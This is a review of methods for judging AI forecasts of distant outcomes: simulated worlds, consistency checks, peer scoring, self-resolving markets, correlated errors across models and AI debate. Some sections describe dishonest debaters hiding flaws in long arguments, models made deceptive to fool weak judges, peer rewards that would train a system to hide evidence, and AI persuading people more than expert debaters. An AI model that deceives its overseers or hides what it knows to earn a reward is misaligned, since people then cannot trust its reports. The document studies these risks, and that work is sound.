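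Knowing the subject didn't always help. Claude Opus 4.6 received figures from Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, with a hint about the kind of data. It mentioned that a currency reform might stop the price rises but still followed the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

Both papers may be right, because the November figures measure how often outcomes exceeded the forecasts, while the scores in Merrill and colleagues' paper depend on how large the errors were. In those scores, a few enormous overestimates can outweigh many small underestimates. The evidence is less clear on whether greater capability makes long-range forecasts worse. In the November tests of the strategy game, more capable models did better at every horizon, but the longest horizon tested was 150 turns.

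Forecasts about AI and society depend heavily on this kind of growth. A model that is usually too cautious but sometimes extrapolates a curve to absurdly high values is hard to correct, because a user can't tell from a single answer which mistake it has made.

### Real events under false names

Another way to build an unfamiliar world is to disguise real events. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses five real stories, including the American tariff increases, the dispute over banning TikTok and a harassment case at a university library in Wuhan. To prevent leakage, the researchers replaced every name and shifted all the dates in each story by up to 180 days. They then asked three language models to identify the real events, and kept changing the text until no model could name any of them.

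Each story was stopped at 25 moments, and six models were asked what would happen next and when. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 75.0 overall, and the bottom three scored between 63 and 64. On the probability questions, always answering 50% earned 50 points out of 100, and two simple rules based on how often similar events had happened earlier in the story scored about 54.

The models were better at rejecting false events than at recognising true ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84 on events that didn't happen and 46 on events that did. The models also tended to predict that whatever dominated the news would continue over the next few days or weeks.

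Some people hope to forecast society by simulating it with many AI agents that play different people. Wang and colleagues tested one such program, MiroFish, on five stories. It scored 63.1, slightly below the 63.4 of the language model it was built on, so simulating the people involved didn't help in this test. One program and five stories are too few to show whether the approach works.

The disguise may not have worked completely. When Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates, the models' scores on the probability questions rose by only one point. The researchers conclude that the models weren't relying on memory, but the scores would also have barely changed if the models had already recognised the disguised stories.

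Wang and colleagues call the disguised stories "counterfactual social worlds", but each one follows the real course of events. The benchmark therefore doesn't test what would have happened under a different policy. Its questions about dates also reach only 90 days ahead.

### Experiments on real people

Real experiments can show what happens to groups of people with and without an intervention. Researchers randomly assign who receives it, and the difference between the groups' average results is the average treatment effect. In 2024 Hewitt and colleagues found that language models could forecast such effects in a wide range of social science studies, as Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) note in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*. This finding is encouraging for questions about how people respond to a message or a small payment. It is weaker evidence about pension reforms,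 which affect everyone at once and give people and politicians decades to react.

When researchers can't run an experiment on a policy, they can estimate what would have happened without it. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for five policy changes that affected a fact-checking system on the Chinese social network Weibo. A statistical model uses the data from before each change to estimate what activity would have been without it. Language models and 12 people then judge whether, up to 90 days later, the policy had raised activity by more than 20%, lowered it by more than 20% or done neither. This makes it possible to score answers to a causal question about a real institution, but the scores are only as reliable as the estimate. If a scandal broke in the same week as a policy change, the scandal's effects would be counted as effects of the policy.

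Ziems and colleagues asked whether larger models would predict people better. Their long-range test used a survey that followed Americans from 1986 to 2019. The models saw a person's answers up to 2011 and had to predict that person's answers in 2019. The best model got 65% right. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often people gave the same answer in 2019 as in 2011.

Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy by another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much computing power in training, and that accuracy would level off at about 77%. The estimate is based on 35 open models with at most 70 billion parameters, without the later training that makes a model follow instructions or reason. The best, Yi 1.5 34B, dates from 2024. They say their results don't predict how well leading reasoning models, or models that can look things up, would do. The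 slow improvement is still consistent with the Fragile Families Challenge, in which better methods predicted children's lives only slightly more accurately than a model with four variables.

Other kinds of prediction improved faster. With more computing power, models got better at estimating how groups of people would answer opinion surveys, especially in countries that English-language websites often mention. A model's general ability explained 60% of the differences in accuracy in Canada but only 6% in Pakistan. Ziems and colleagues didn't expect larger models to do better on about a third of the psychological experiments, including some on how people deal with risk. An AI system might therefore predict the response to a tax reform better in Canada than in Pakistan, and even in Canada it might misjudge how people react to risk.

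### Whether skill in a game carries over to a country

Models that do well in the simulated worlds also tend to do well on some real questions. The model ranking in *ForecastBench-Sim* had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking in Metaculus's FutureEval, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.86 with Prophet Arena, which uses questions from prediction markets, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. Most of this agreement probably reflects general ability, since more capable models do better at almost everything. After adjusting for general ability, Lee and colleagues found no clear relation with any of the three. All three consist mainly of short-range questions, so they can't show whether skill in a simulated world carries over to questions about outcomes decades ahead.

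The simulated worlds also lack much of what makes real societies hard to predict. Freeciv has a fixed list of technologies, so nobody can discover anything the programmers didn't think of. The people in Starsim don't stay at home when they hear an epidemic is coming, and no mayor in Micropolis reads the forecast and acts on it. An AI system that did well in all three could still fail at real long-horizon questions.

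Poor results in a game don't necessarily carry over to real questions either. A model may know much more about how real governments behave than about how Freeciv's computer players do, and it could look for similar cases when answering a real question. The games might also be hard for people. In the June pilot, ten people answered 24 questions about Freeciv, and their average forecast was about as accurate as giving every possible answer the same probability.

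Alexander's better argument for these tests is that the gap in accuracy between plain, conditional and causal questions might be similar in games and real societies, even though real societies are harder to forecast. If models were nearly as good at causal questions as at plain ones in several very different simulators, that would be some reason to trust their causal answers about real policies about as much as their plain forecasts. The November results don't allow this comparison yet, because Lee and colleagues tested conditional questions in the strategy game and causal questions in the epidemic.

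Simulators could also be used to train models, since they generate unlimited questions with known answers. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained this way becomes better at forecasting real events.

For now, simulated worlds can test parts of a policy question. For Intercept, researchers could check whether an AI system correctly predicts how many infections a nasal spray would prevent if half the population used it. They would need another way to find out how many people would use it and whether somebody else would have developed it without the $500 million.

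## Checks that need no outcome: logical consistency and agreement among forecasters

A simulated world can be run to its end in minutes, but the outcome of a real question about 2075 won't be known until then. Two kinds of check don't need an outcome. One looks for contradictions among a forecaster's answers, and the other scores forecasters by comparing their answers with one another. Both can expose bad forecasts, but they tend to miss mistakes that a forecaster makes consistently and other forecasters share.

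### Contradictions that anyone can spot

A consistency check tests whether answers to logically related questions contradict each other. For example, someone who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a 40% chance of getting through the group stage has contradicted themselves, because a team must get through the group stage to win. At least one of the two answers must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using such contradictions to test AI systems on questions whose answers people can't mark right or wrong.

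GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did badly on these checks. For example, when Fluri and colleagues asked them to forecast a sporting record in successive years, the models sometimes predicted a worse record for one year than for the year before, although a record can only improve or stay the same.

Greater ability doesn't entirely remove inconsistency. The chess program Leela plays far better than any human, yet turning or mirroring certain positions in ways that make no difference to the game changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. Large contradictions like this were rare, but letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced their number only three- to sevenfold.

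### Seven answers about 2075

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed the idea into ten rules for probabilities. To see how the main ones work, imagine that a finance ministry asks an AI system about the state pension age and a possible drug against ageing. It asks each question in a separate conversation and gets these answers:

| Question | Answer |
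|---|---|
| Will the pension age be 75 or higher in 2075? | 30% |
| Will it be below 75 in 2075? | 80% |
| Will it be 70 or higher in 2075? | 25% |
| Will a drug that slows ageing be on sale by 2050? | 40% |
| If the drug is on sale by 2050, will the pension age be 75 or higher in 2075? | 50% |
| If the drug is not on sale by 2050, will the pension age be 75 or higher in 2075? | 10% |
| Will the drug be on sale by 2050 and the pension age be 75 or higher in 2075? | 15% |

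Each answer looks reasonable by itself, but together they break four rules:

- Negation: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Here they add up to 110%.
- Consequence: if one event implies another, the second must be at least as likely. A pension age of 75 is also above 70, so the third answer should be at least 30%.
- Conditional: the probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. That is 0.4 × 50% = 20%, not 15%.
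- Expected evidence: the weighted average of the two "if" answers must equal the plain forecast. It is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%, not 30%.

The last two rules are especially useful because they apply to conditional questions, which may never resolve. The ministry can already see that the 50% is inconsistent with the other answers, whatever happens with the drug.

### How large is a contradiction?

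Even a good forecaster might say 48% one day and 50% the next, so researchers need to distinguish small contradictions from large ones. Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it whatever happens, which they call arbitrage.

Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. A trader replaces these numbers with 44.95% and 55.05%, which add up to 100%. For each of the two questions, the trader earns the logarithm of the new probability of the actual outcome divided by the old one. If the event happens, the trader earns

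ln(0.4495/0.5) + ln(0.4495/0.4) ≈ 0.01.

The 0.4 is there because a 60% chance of the opposite leaves 40% for the event. If the event doesn't happen, the trader earns ln(0.5505/0.5) + ln(0.5505/0.6), which is also about 0.01. No other pair of numbers would guarantee more. In general, if the forecaster gives a to an event and b to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

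With 0.5 and 0.6, this is −2 ln(√0.2 + √0.3), or about 0.01 again. Paleka and colleagues count any profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. The ministry's 30% and 80% give a profit of 0.013, so they fail the check.

The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points less than 100%, but they give a larger profit, 0.057, because the first answer implies an 11% chance of the opposite, eleven times the 1% given in the second.

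### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but a user also wants to know whether a system with fewer contradictions is likely to forecast better. Paleka and colleagues tested this by calculating how strongly the size of a forecaster's contradictions correlated with its Brier score on questions that resolved between May and August 2024. A correlation near 1 means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

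| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency with the conditional rule predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. Consistency with the negation rule predicted it fairly well on one set but was misleading on the other. Consistency and accuracy are linked partly because more capable models are better at both logic and forecasting. But scores on a general knowledge test correlated less with accuracy (0.55 and 0.38) than consistency with the conditional rule did, so the conditional rule seems to measure more than general capability.

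These results come from a few forecasters built on 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models often gave contradictory forecasts. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, failed more than half of its negation checks.

Newer models do better on easy checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the Prophet Arena benchmark, reports that most models did very well on two simple measures of consistency. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used a harder test and found many contradictions. They showed 15 models a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 days and asked 14 related questions about the next day, each in a separate session. One model gave a 40.00% chance of a small fall and a 38.33% chance of a small rise, but an 81.67% chance of one or the other, when the two add up to 78.33%.

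Andrews and Sarkar also measured the profit a trader could guarantee, but per dollar staked. It ranged from 0.2 cents for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least consistent. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but gave nearly the same ranking (rank correlation 0.91). Leakage may have affected some models' accuracy scores.

Consistency also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. For the most consistent model, adding irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Adding a news headline about the company or instructions on how to forecast also increased it. Questions that linked two stocks or several days produced more contradictions than questions about one stock on one day. This is a bad sign for long-horizon questions, which usually involve many linked events and a lot of background material.

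None of these studies shows that consistency correlates with accuracy over decades, because the questions resolved within a day or a few months. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks based on 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Anybody can run these checks now and find out in 2028 whether the more consistent systems were more accurate, though that test will cover only about four years.

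### Consistent and wrong

Even if contradictions are a sign of bad forecasts, removing them may not make the forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested a program that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and then adjusts the answers until they fit together. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules that the program enforced, but they didn't become reliably more consistent on other rules, or more accurate.

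The earlier example suggests why. Replacing 50% and 60% with 44.95% and 55.05% guarantees a better logarithmic score for the two answers together, but only by 0.01. If the event was 90% likely, the new answers are about as bad as the old ones. Answers of 90% and 10% would improve the score by 1.4 if the event happened.

A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still be very wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A system that answers 50% to every question also passes the negation and expected evidence checks.

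The pension question shows how this could happen with sensible-looking answers. Suppose the ministry consults two new systems. They agree that the chance of a pension age of 75 or higher is 50% with the drug and 10% without it, but they disagree about the drug:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Drug on sale by 2050 | 40% | 5% |
| Pension age 75 or higher in 2075 | 26% | 12% |
| Pension age below 75 in 2075 | 74% | 88% |
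| Both the drug and a pension age of 75 or higher | 20% | 2.5% |

Both systems pass every check, though at most one can be right about the drug. Similarly, if FutureSearch's system assumed in every answer that AI won't transform drug development, its answers could be fully consistent even if that assumption was false. Passing a check is therefore only weak evidence that a set of answers is accurate, although failing one is a good reason to distrust them.

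### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Comparing several forecasters might reveal mistakes that one forecaster makes consistently. This is partly why it seemed reassuring that two AI systems and a superforecaster gave similar answers about respiratory infections in 2040. Economists have also designed peer scoring methods, which reward forecasters based only on one another's answers.

The simplest method rewards people for giving the same answer, but this discourages them from sharing what only they know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which two players label the same picture and score if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should just write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know which kind it is.

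The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is meant to solve this problem by asking people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of a group of economists say a pension scheme will fail by 2075, but the group predicted on average that 20% would say so. Everyone who said it would fail gets the bonus. People usually treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so they tend to expect it to be more common than people with other opinions do. They can therefore expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. The argument holds only if the group is large, its members started from the same beliefs, and the other members answer honestly.

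Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and found little good evidence that they work. Most tests of the truth serum told people that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the scoring, and this often worked. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while those who had to pay gave 44%. A third group, who were told that honesty paid, said 47%. But this shows the effect of the announcement, not of the scoring. In another experiment, people who played a simple peer-scored game many times soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better than the truth, and they were less honest than people who got a fixed payment.

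### One team predicts the other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simpler method, which divides good forecasters into two teams and rewards each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other team to research a question carefully does best by researching it carefully too. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded long-range forecasts in much the same way.

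To test the idea, they asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten things for 30 June, such as COVID cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly divided the participants into three groups and offered each group $100 prizes. One group could win them for accuracy, another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lot. These were the median errors, measured relative to the average of the group with prizes by lot (lower is better):

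| | Error of the central forecast | Error of the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lot | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the accuracy of the central forecast, people who tried to match the superforecasters did about as well as people who tried to match reality (p = 0.40). They did slightly worse on the other measure (p = 0.03). Both groups did clearly better than the group whose prizes were awarded by lot.

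Lehmann points out that this experiment didn't really test the proposed method, because the participants were predicting superforecasters' answers rather than those of another team like their own. The superforecasters were themselves competing for accuracy prizes. The result shows that people make a similar effort when their target is a group they have reason to trust, but no group has earned that trust on questions about 2075.

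Karger and colleagues also used the method on causal questions during the pandemic. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US policies would affect COVID deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar. That showed the method was practical, but there was no outcome to check the estimates against.

One way reciprocal scoring can fail is that forecasters can agree on an answer without researching it. For example, three people might forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. A lazy guess is 0, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious research gives 500 million. If they are paid only for agreeing, all three can say 0 and earn as much as if they had done the research. Including one person who is known to always do the research would solve this, as long as everybody who does the research expects the others to reach the same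 number.

Another problem is that forecasters have a reason to ignore information the other team may not have, such as an important article in a rare language. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This wouldn't work with 50 copies of the same AI system if they all ran the same searches. They would all find the article or all miss it, so the chance of missing it would stay at about 90%.

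There is better evidence that peer scores can identify good human forecasters. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used them to rank people in 14 sets of forecasts without looking at the outcomes. They averaged the forecasts of the top tenth, or of the top ten people if that was more. These averages were more accurate overall than the forecasts produced by four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts. Peer scores can identify good forecasters when the better ones tend to agree on the truth while others make different mistakes.

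### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a prediction market that pays out without waiting for an outcome. It works like this:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and then reports a probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If this is 1%, the market lasts for 100 reports on average, and nobody knows in advance which will be the last.
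3. The last few forecasters get a flat fee.
4. All the others get a payment based on whether they moved the forecast closer to the final report.

If the previous report was p, the forecaster says q and the final report is r, the payment is

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the logarithmic score with the final report in place of the outcome. The average penalty under this score is the cross-entropy between the two forecasts, so a forecaster's payment is the amount by which they reduce the cross-entropy.

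Suppose the previous report on the pension question was 20% and a forecaster raises it to 30%. If the final report is 40%, the forecaster earns 0.4 × ln(1.5) + 0.6 × ln(0.875), or about 0.08. If the final report is 10%, the forecaster loses about 0.08.

The flat fee is meant to stop forecasters from gaining by misleading those who report after them. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example with just two forecasters. The first is paid by a plain logarithmic score against the second's report. The first believes an event has a 49% chance, and the second knows almost nothing. If the first says 49%, the second will say about the same, and the first scores −0.69. If the first says 99% and the second believes it, the second will also say about 99%, and the first gets a much better score of −0.06. The flat fee ensures that several people with their own evidence always report after anyone whose payment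 depends on the final report, so a lie has little effect on that report.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is each forecaster's best strategy if the others are honest too. The proof makes five assumptions:

- Forecasters are perfectly rational and indifferent to risk, and everyone knows this.
- They all start from the same beliefs before they see their own evidence, and everyone knows this too.
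- Different evidence leads to different probabilities, so others can work out a forecaster's evidence from the report.
- Once the outcome is fixed, one forecaster's evidence says nothing further about another's.
- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, but nobody's is close to decisive.

The fourth assumption, conditional independence, rules out shared mistakes. Two doctors roughly satisfy it if they run separate tests on a patient, but not if they read the same laboratory report, because an error in the report would mislead both.

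Forecasters could also all repeat the same number regardless of their evidence. Everyone except the first would then earn nothing from the scoring, less than they would earn by being honest. Srinivasan and colleagues left testing the market with real forecasters to later work.

### Models that make the same mistakes

AI systems have no use for money, but developers could use the payments as a reward in training. Whether the proof would then apply depends on whether its assumptions hold for AI systems. Systems trained on similar text might well start from similar beliefs, as the second assumption requires, but that shared text also makes them unlikely to have the independent evidence that the fourth requires. They also aren't perfectly rational, since they contradict themselves.

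In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. This probably exaggerates how similar their mistakes are, because Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. By this measure, a forecaster who always says 50% and another who always says 60% have perfectly correlated errors, even if they have never read the same text. The models' shared bias is stronger evidence of similar mistakes, since all three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Combining their forecasts wouldn't remove that bias.

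*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on questions with known answers, models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Majority voting can't correct such errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so for most of the questions the vote got wrong, some model had given the correct answer.

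Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain how often two models will both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate at which both accept the same one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accepted 20% of false claims and their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, this would rise to 9.8%.

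Using models from different families did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models. They used simple classifiers to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

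The same study combines agreement with consistency by asking models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, and this can be detected without knowing the answer. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check can't distinguish them from two models that are right. In the models' written answers, between 30% and 78% of the shared errors were of the detectable kind. Training a model to be more consistent could make this check less useful, because its remaining mistakes would be harder to detect.

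Adding human forecasters would bring in different evidence, as long as they don't get their forecasts from the same AI systems. Spiro looked for signs that Metaculus users had moved towards the models' forecasts after ChatGPT came out, and found no clear effect beyond what new information could explain. But the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Peer prediction between language models

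*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer scoring to AI, scoring a model's answer by how much it helps to predict other models' answers. A separate model, which can be much weaker, first estimates how likely another model's answer is. It then reads the answer being scored and estimates again. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. If the probability rises from 10% to 30%, for example, the score is ln(3), or about 1.1.

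Qiu and colleagues used these scores to train a model with 8 billion parameters that had deliberately been made less truthful. The training restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the model making the predictions had only 0.135 billion parameters. When they instead used a weak model to judge deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, its judgments were less accurate than random guessing.

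These tests used questions with known answers, so they don't show that the method improves forecasts. The theory behind it also assumes either that all the models start from the same beliefs or that the pool of models is large and varied. Even then, it proves only that models score best by reporting what they believe. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and Han, 2025) proves a similar result for a group of models that evaluate one another. If every model has learned the same false belief, they all earn a good score by reporting it honestly.

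### How a shared mistake earns a reward

This problem could be serious in a self-resolving market on whether respiratory infections will halve by 2040. Suppose the true chance is 40%, because AI is about to speed up drug development. Most systems in the market have learned from the same articles, which say the halving won't happen, and they estimate the chance at 7%. The current forecast is 10%, and one system lowers it to 7%. Another system has found good evidence about AI and would raise the forecast to 40%, but later systems would treat that as an error and lower it back to 7%.

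| Report | Payment if the final report is 7% | Average payment if the market paid by the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | +0.006 | −0.12 |
| 40% | −0.28 | +0.31 |

The better-informed system loses money because it is right. If it could predict the final report, it would do best to give 7% as well, so training on these payments would teach it to hide what it had found. A consistency check wouldn't catch the mistake, since 7% for a halving is consistent with 93% against. The mistake would show only in the systems' explanations, where a reader could notice that they all make the same assumption about AI.

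## Judging the reasoning instead of the answer

People can check the reasoning behind a forecast for 2040 without waiting for the outcome. They can check whether the facts are right, whether the conclusion follows from them, and what the argument leaves out. This helps only if the parts they can check are the ones the forecast depends on, and if they can tell bad arguments from good ones.

### Taking an answer apart

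FutureSearch's explanation for its 7% mixes several kinds of claim. The table lists some of them, along with a value judgement that a donor to Intercept would have to add:

| Claim | Kind | Can a reader check it today? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200 viruses cause colds | Sourced fact | Yes, in minutes |
| Fifty years of vaccine efforts have failed, so the next attempt probably will too | Base rate | The failures, yes; whether the next fourteen years will resemble them, no |
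| Few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness | Causal claim about behaviour | Partly, from sales of similar products |
| AI won't transform drug development before 2040 | Assumption about the future | No |
| Preventing colds is worth $500 million | Value judgement | Only against the reader's own values |

A reader can change the claims one at a time to see which ones most affect the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 7% came from multiplying a 35% chance that a preventative is on sale in time, a 25% chance that enough people then use it, and an 80% chance that this halves infections. This leaves out clean indoor air, which could also reduce infections. If AI doubled the first number, the answer would be 14%. If instead the product were a yearly shot rather than a daily spray, and that raised the chance of wide use to 75%, the answer would be 21%. Both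 changes together would give 42%.

The number of causes of colds is the easiest claim to check, but it matters least. The answer would hardly change if colds turned out to have 150 causes instead of 200, but it depends heavily on the claim about AI, which nobody can check. The 7% could therefore be far too low even if all 212 of FutureSearch's sources are accurate.

### Two AI systems argue before a judge

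Few people have time to read 212 sources, and reading them wouldn't reveal what the system had left out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that a second AI system should look for the problems. The two systems would take turns arguing for different answers, and a human who knows less than either would decide which one won. Developers would train the systems to win such debates.

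Debate could greatly reduce the number of claims a judge has to check. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, which makes a million claims at the bottom level. In a debate, the opponent picks one claim at each level to challenge as false, so the judge has to check only the bottom-level claim they end up at.

Debate works only if honesty is the winning strategy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes the hypothesis that lies are easier to refute than the truth when both sides debate as well as possible. For example, if a debater claims that every cold vaccine failed for lack of money, the opponent can refute the claim with just one well-funded vaccine that failed.

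Irving and his co-authors had doubts about this. Many judgements require weighing several lines of evidence, while a debate follows one. A debater could summarise all the evidence and let the opponent attack the summary, but the judge might need to understand probabilistic reasoning to tell whether it weighs the evidence correctly. Some good arguments may also depend on concepts that the judge can't grasp. Both problems affect long-horizon forecasts, which usually have no single decisive fact. The 7% depends on how much weight to give fifty years of failure against recent progress in AI, and two debaters could disagree about that even if they agreed on every fact.

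### Experiments with debate

The early experiments mostly used reading comprehension. The debaters could read a long story, and the judge had to answer a question about it without seeing the text. Debates of one or two turns did not make human judges significantly more accurate. In 2024 Khan and colleagues got much better results with language models as debaters, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%.

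Some of that improvement probably came from the debaters quoting the story to a judge who couldn't read it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text, and that studies of mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains. This matters for forecasts because the evidence is often public. A finance minister can look up past pension reforms but mainly needs help deciding what they imply about the next one.

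To test whether the opponent matters, researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer, which may be wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made this comparison with disputed claims about COVID and the climate. A single adviser helped language-model judges a lot when it argued for the truth and misled them badly when it didn't. The judges' accuracy was more stable with two debaters, though GPT-4o's verdicts still depended partly on whether the correct side spoke first.

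A single good adviser can therefore be more useful than a debate, but only to someone who already knows the adviser is good. On long-horizon questions, users can't tell this from the adviser's record, so debate, the more stable method, seems safer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examined whether debate can overcome what judges already believe. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), while a single adviser produced no such improvement. This is a real achievement because people started with mostly wrong beliefs. But they were still wrong 42% of the time, and if they were choosing between two answers, guessing would have been right half the time. Only debate produced a significant gain, but that doesn't prove it works better than a single adviser, because the difference between the two could be due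 to chance.

When weaker language models were the judges, debate mostly didn't help them the way it had helped people, and it sometimes made them less accurate. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to check thousands of forecasts automatically.

All these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, because they needed those answers to count how often the judges were right. Scientists had evidence even on the disputed claims about COVID and the climate. The honest debater could therefore point to evidence that settled the question, whereas no such evidence exists yet about respiratory infections in 2040.

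The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closer to a debate about the distant future. Its human participants argued about 2100 for four months, without a judge, and hardly changed their minds. Researchers could get better evidence by holding AI debates about questions that resolve within a few months and comparing the judges' Brier scores before and after each debate. This would at least test whether debate helps when the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet.

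### Flaws that nobody can find

An honest debater can point out a flaw only after finding it. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 100-step argument for a false conclusion. At least one step must be wrong, but the error may be so well hidden that neither debater knows where it is. If only one step is wrong, a judge who has time to check ten steps at random has a 10% chance of picking it. The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

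Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which gives the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its main claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each of them.
3. The prover picks one whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
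4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that the judge can check.

The estimator can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right without finding the flaw. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. The prover can't easily object, because it can't identify the wrong step either.

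The estimator could treat an honest 100-step argument the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that honest provers can find stable arguments, whose conclusions hardly change when the probabilities of the steps change slightly. They prove that, under this assumption, an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one.

The three-step argument about respiratory infections is stable, because raising each of its probabilities by one percentage point changes the result only from 7% to 7.6%. But the method also has to end with a claim that the judge can check. Even if the debaters broke "AI won't transform drug development before 2040" into claims about laboratories, clinical trials and regulators in the 2030s, the judge couldn't check most of them today.

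### Persuasive arguments that aren't true

Judging reasoning also assumes that people find good arguments more convincing than bad ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

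The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They still did 4.1 points worse than the AI. The difference disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person.

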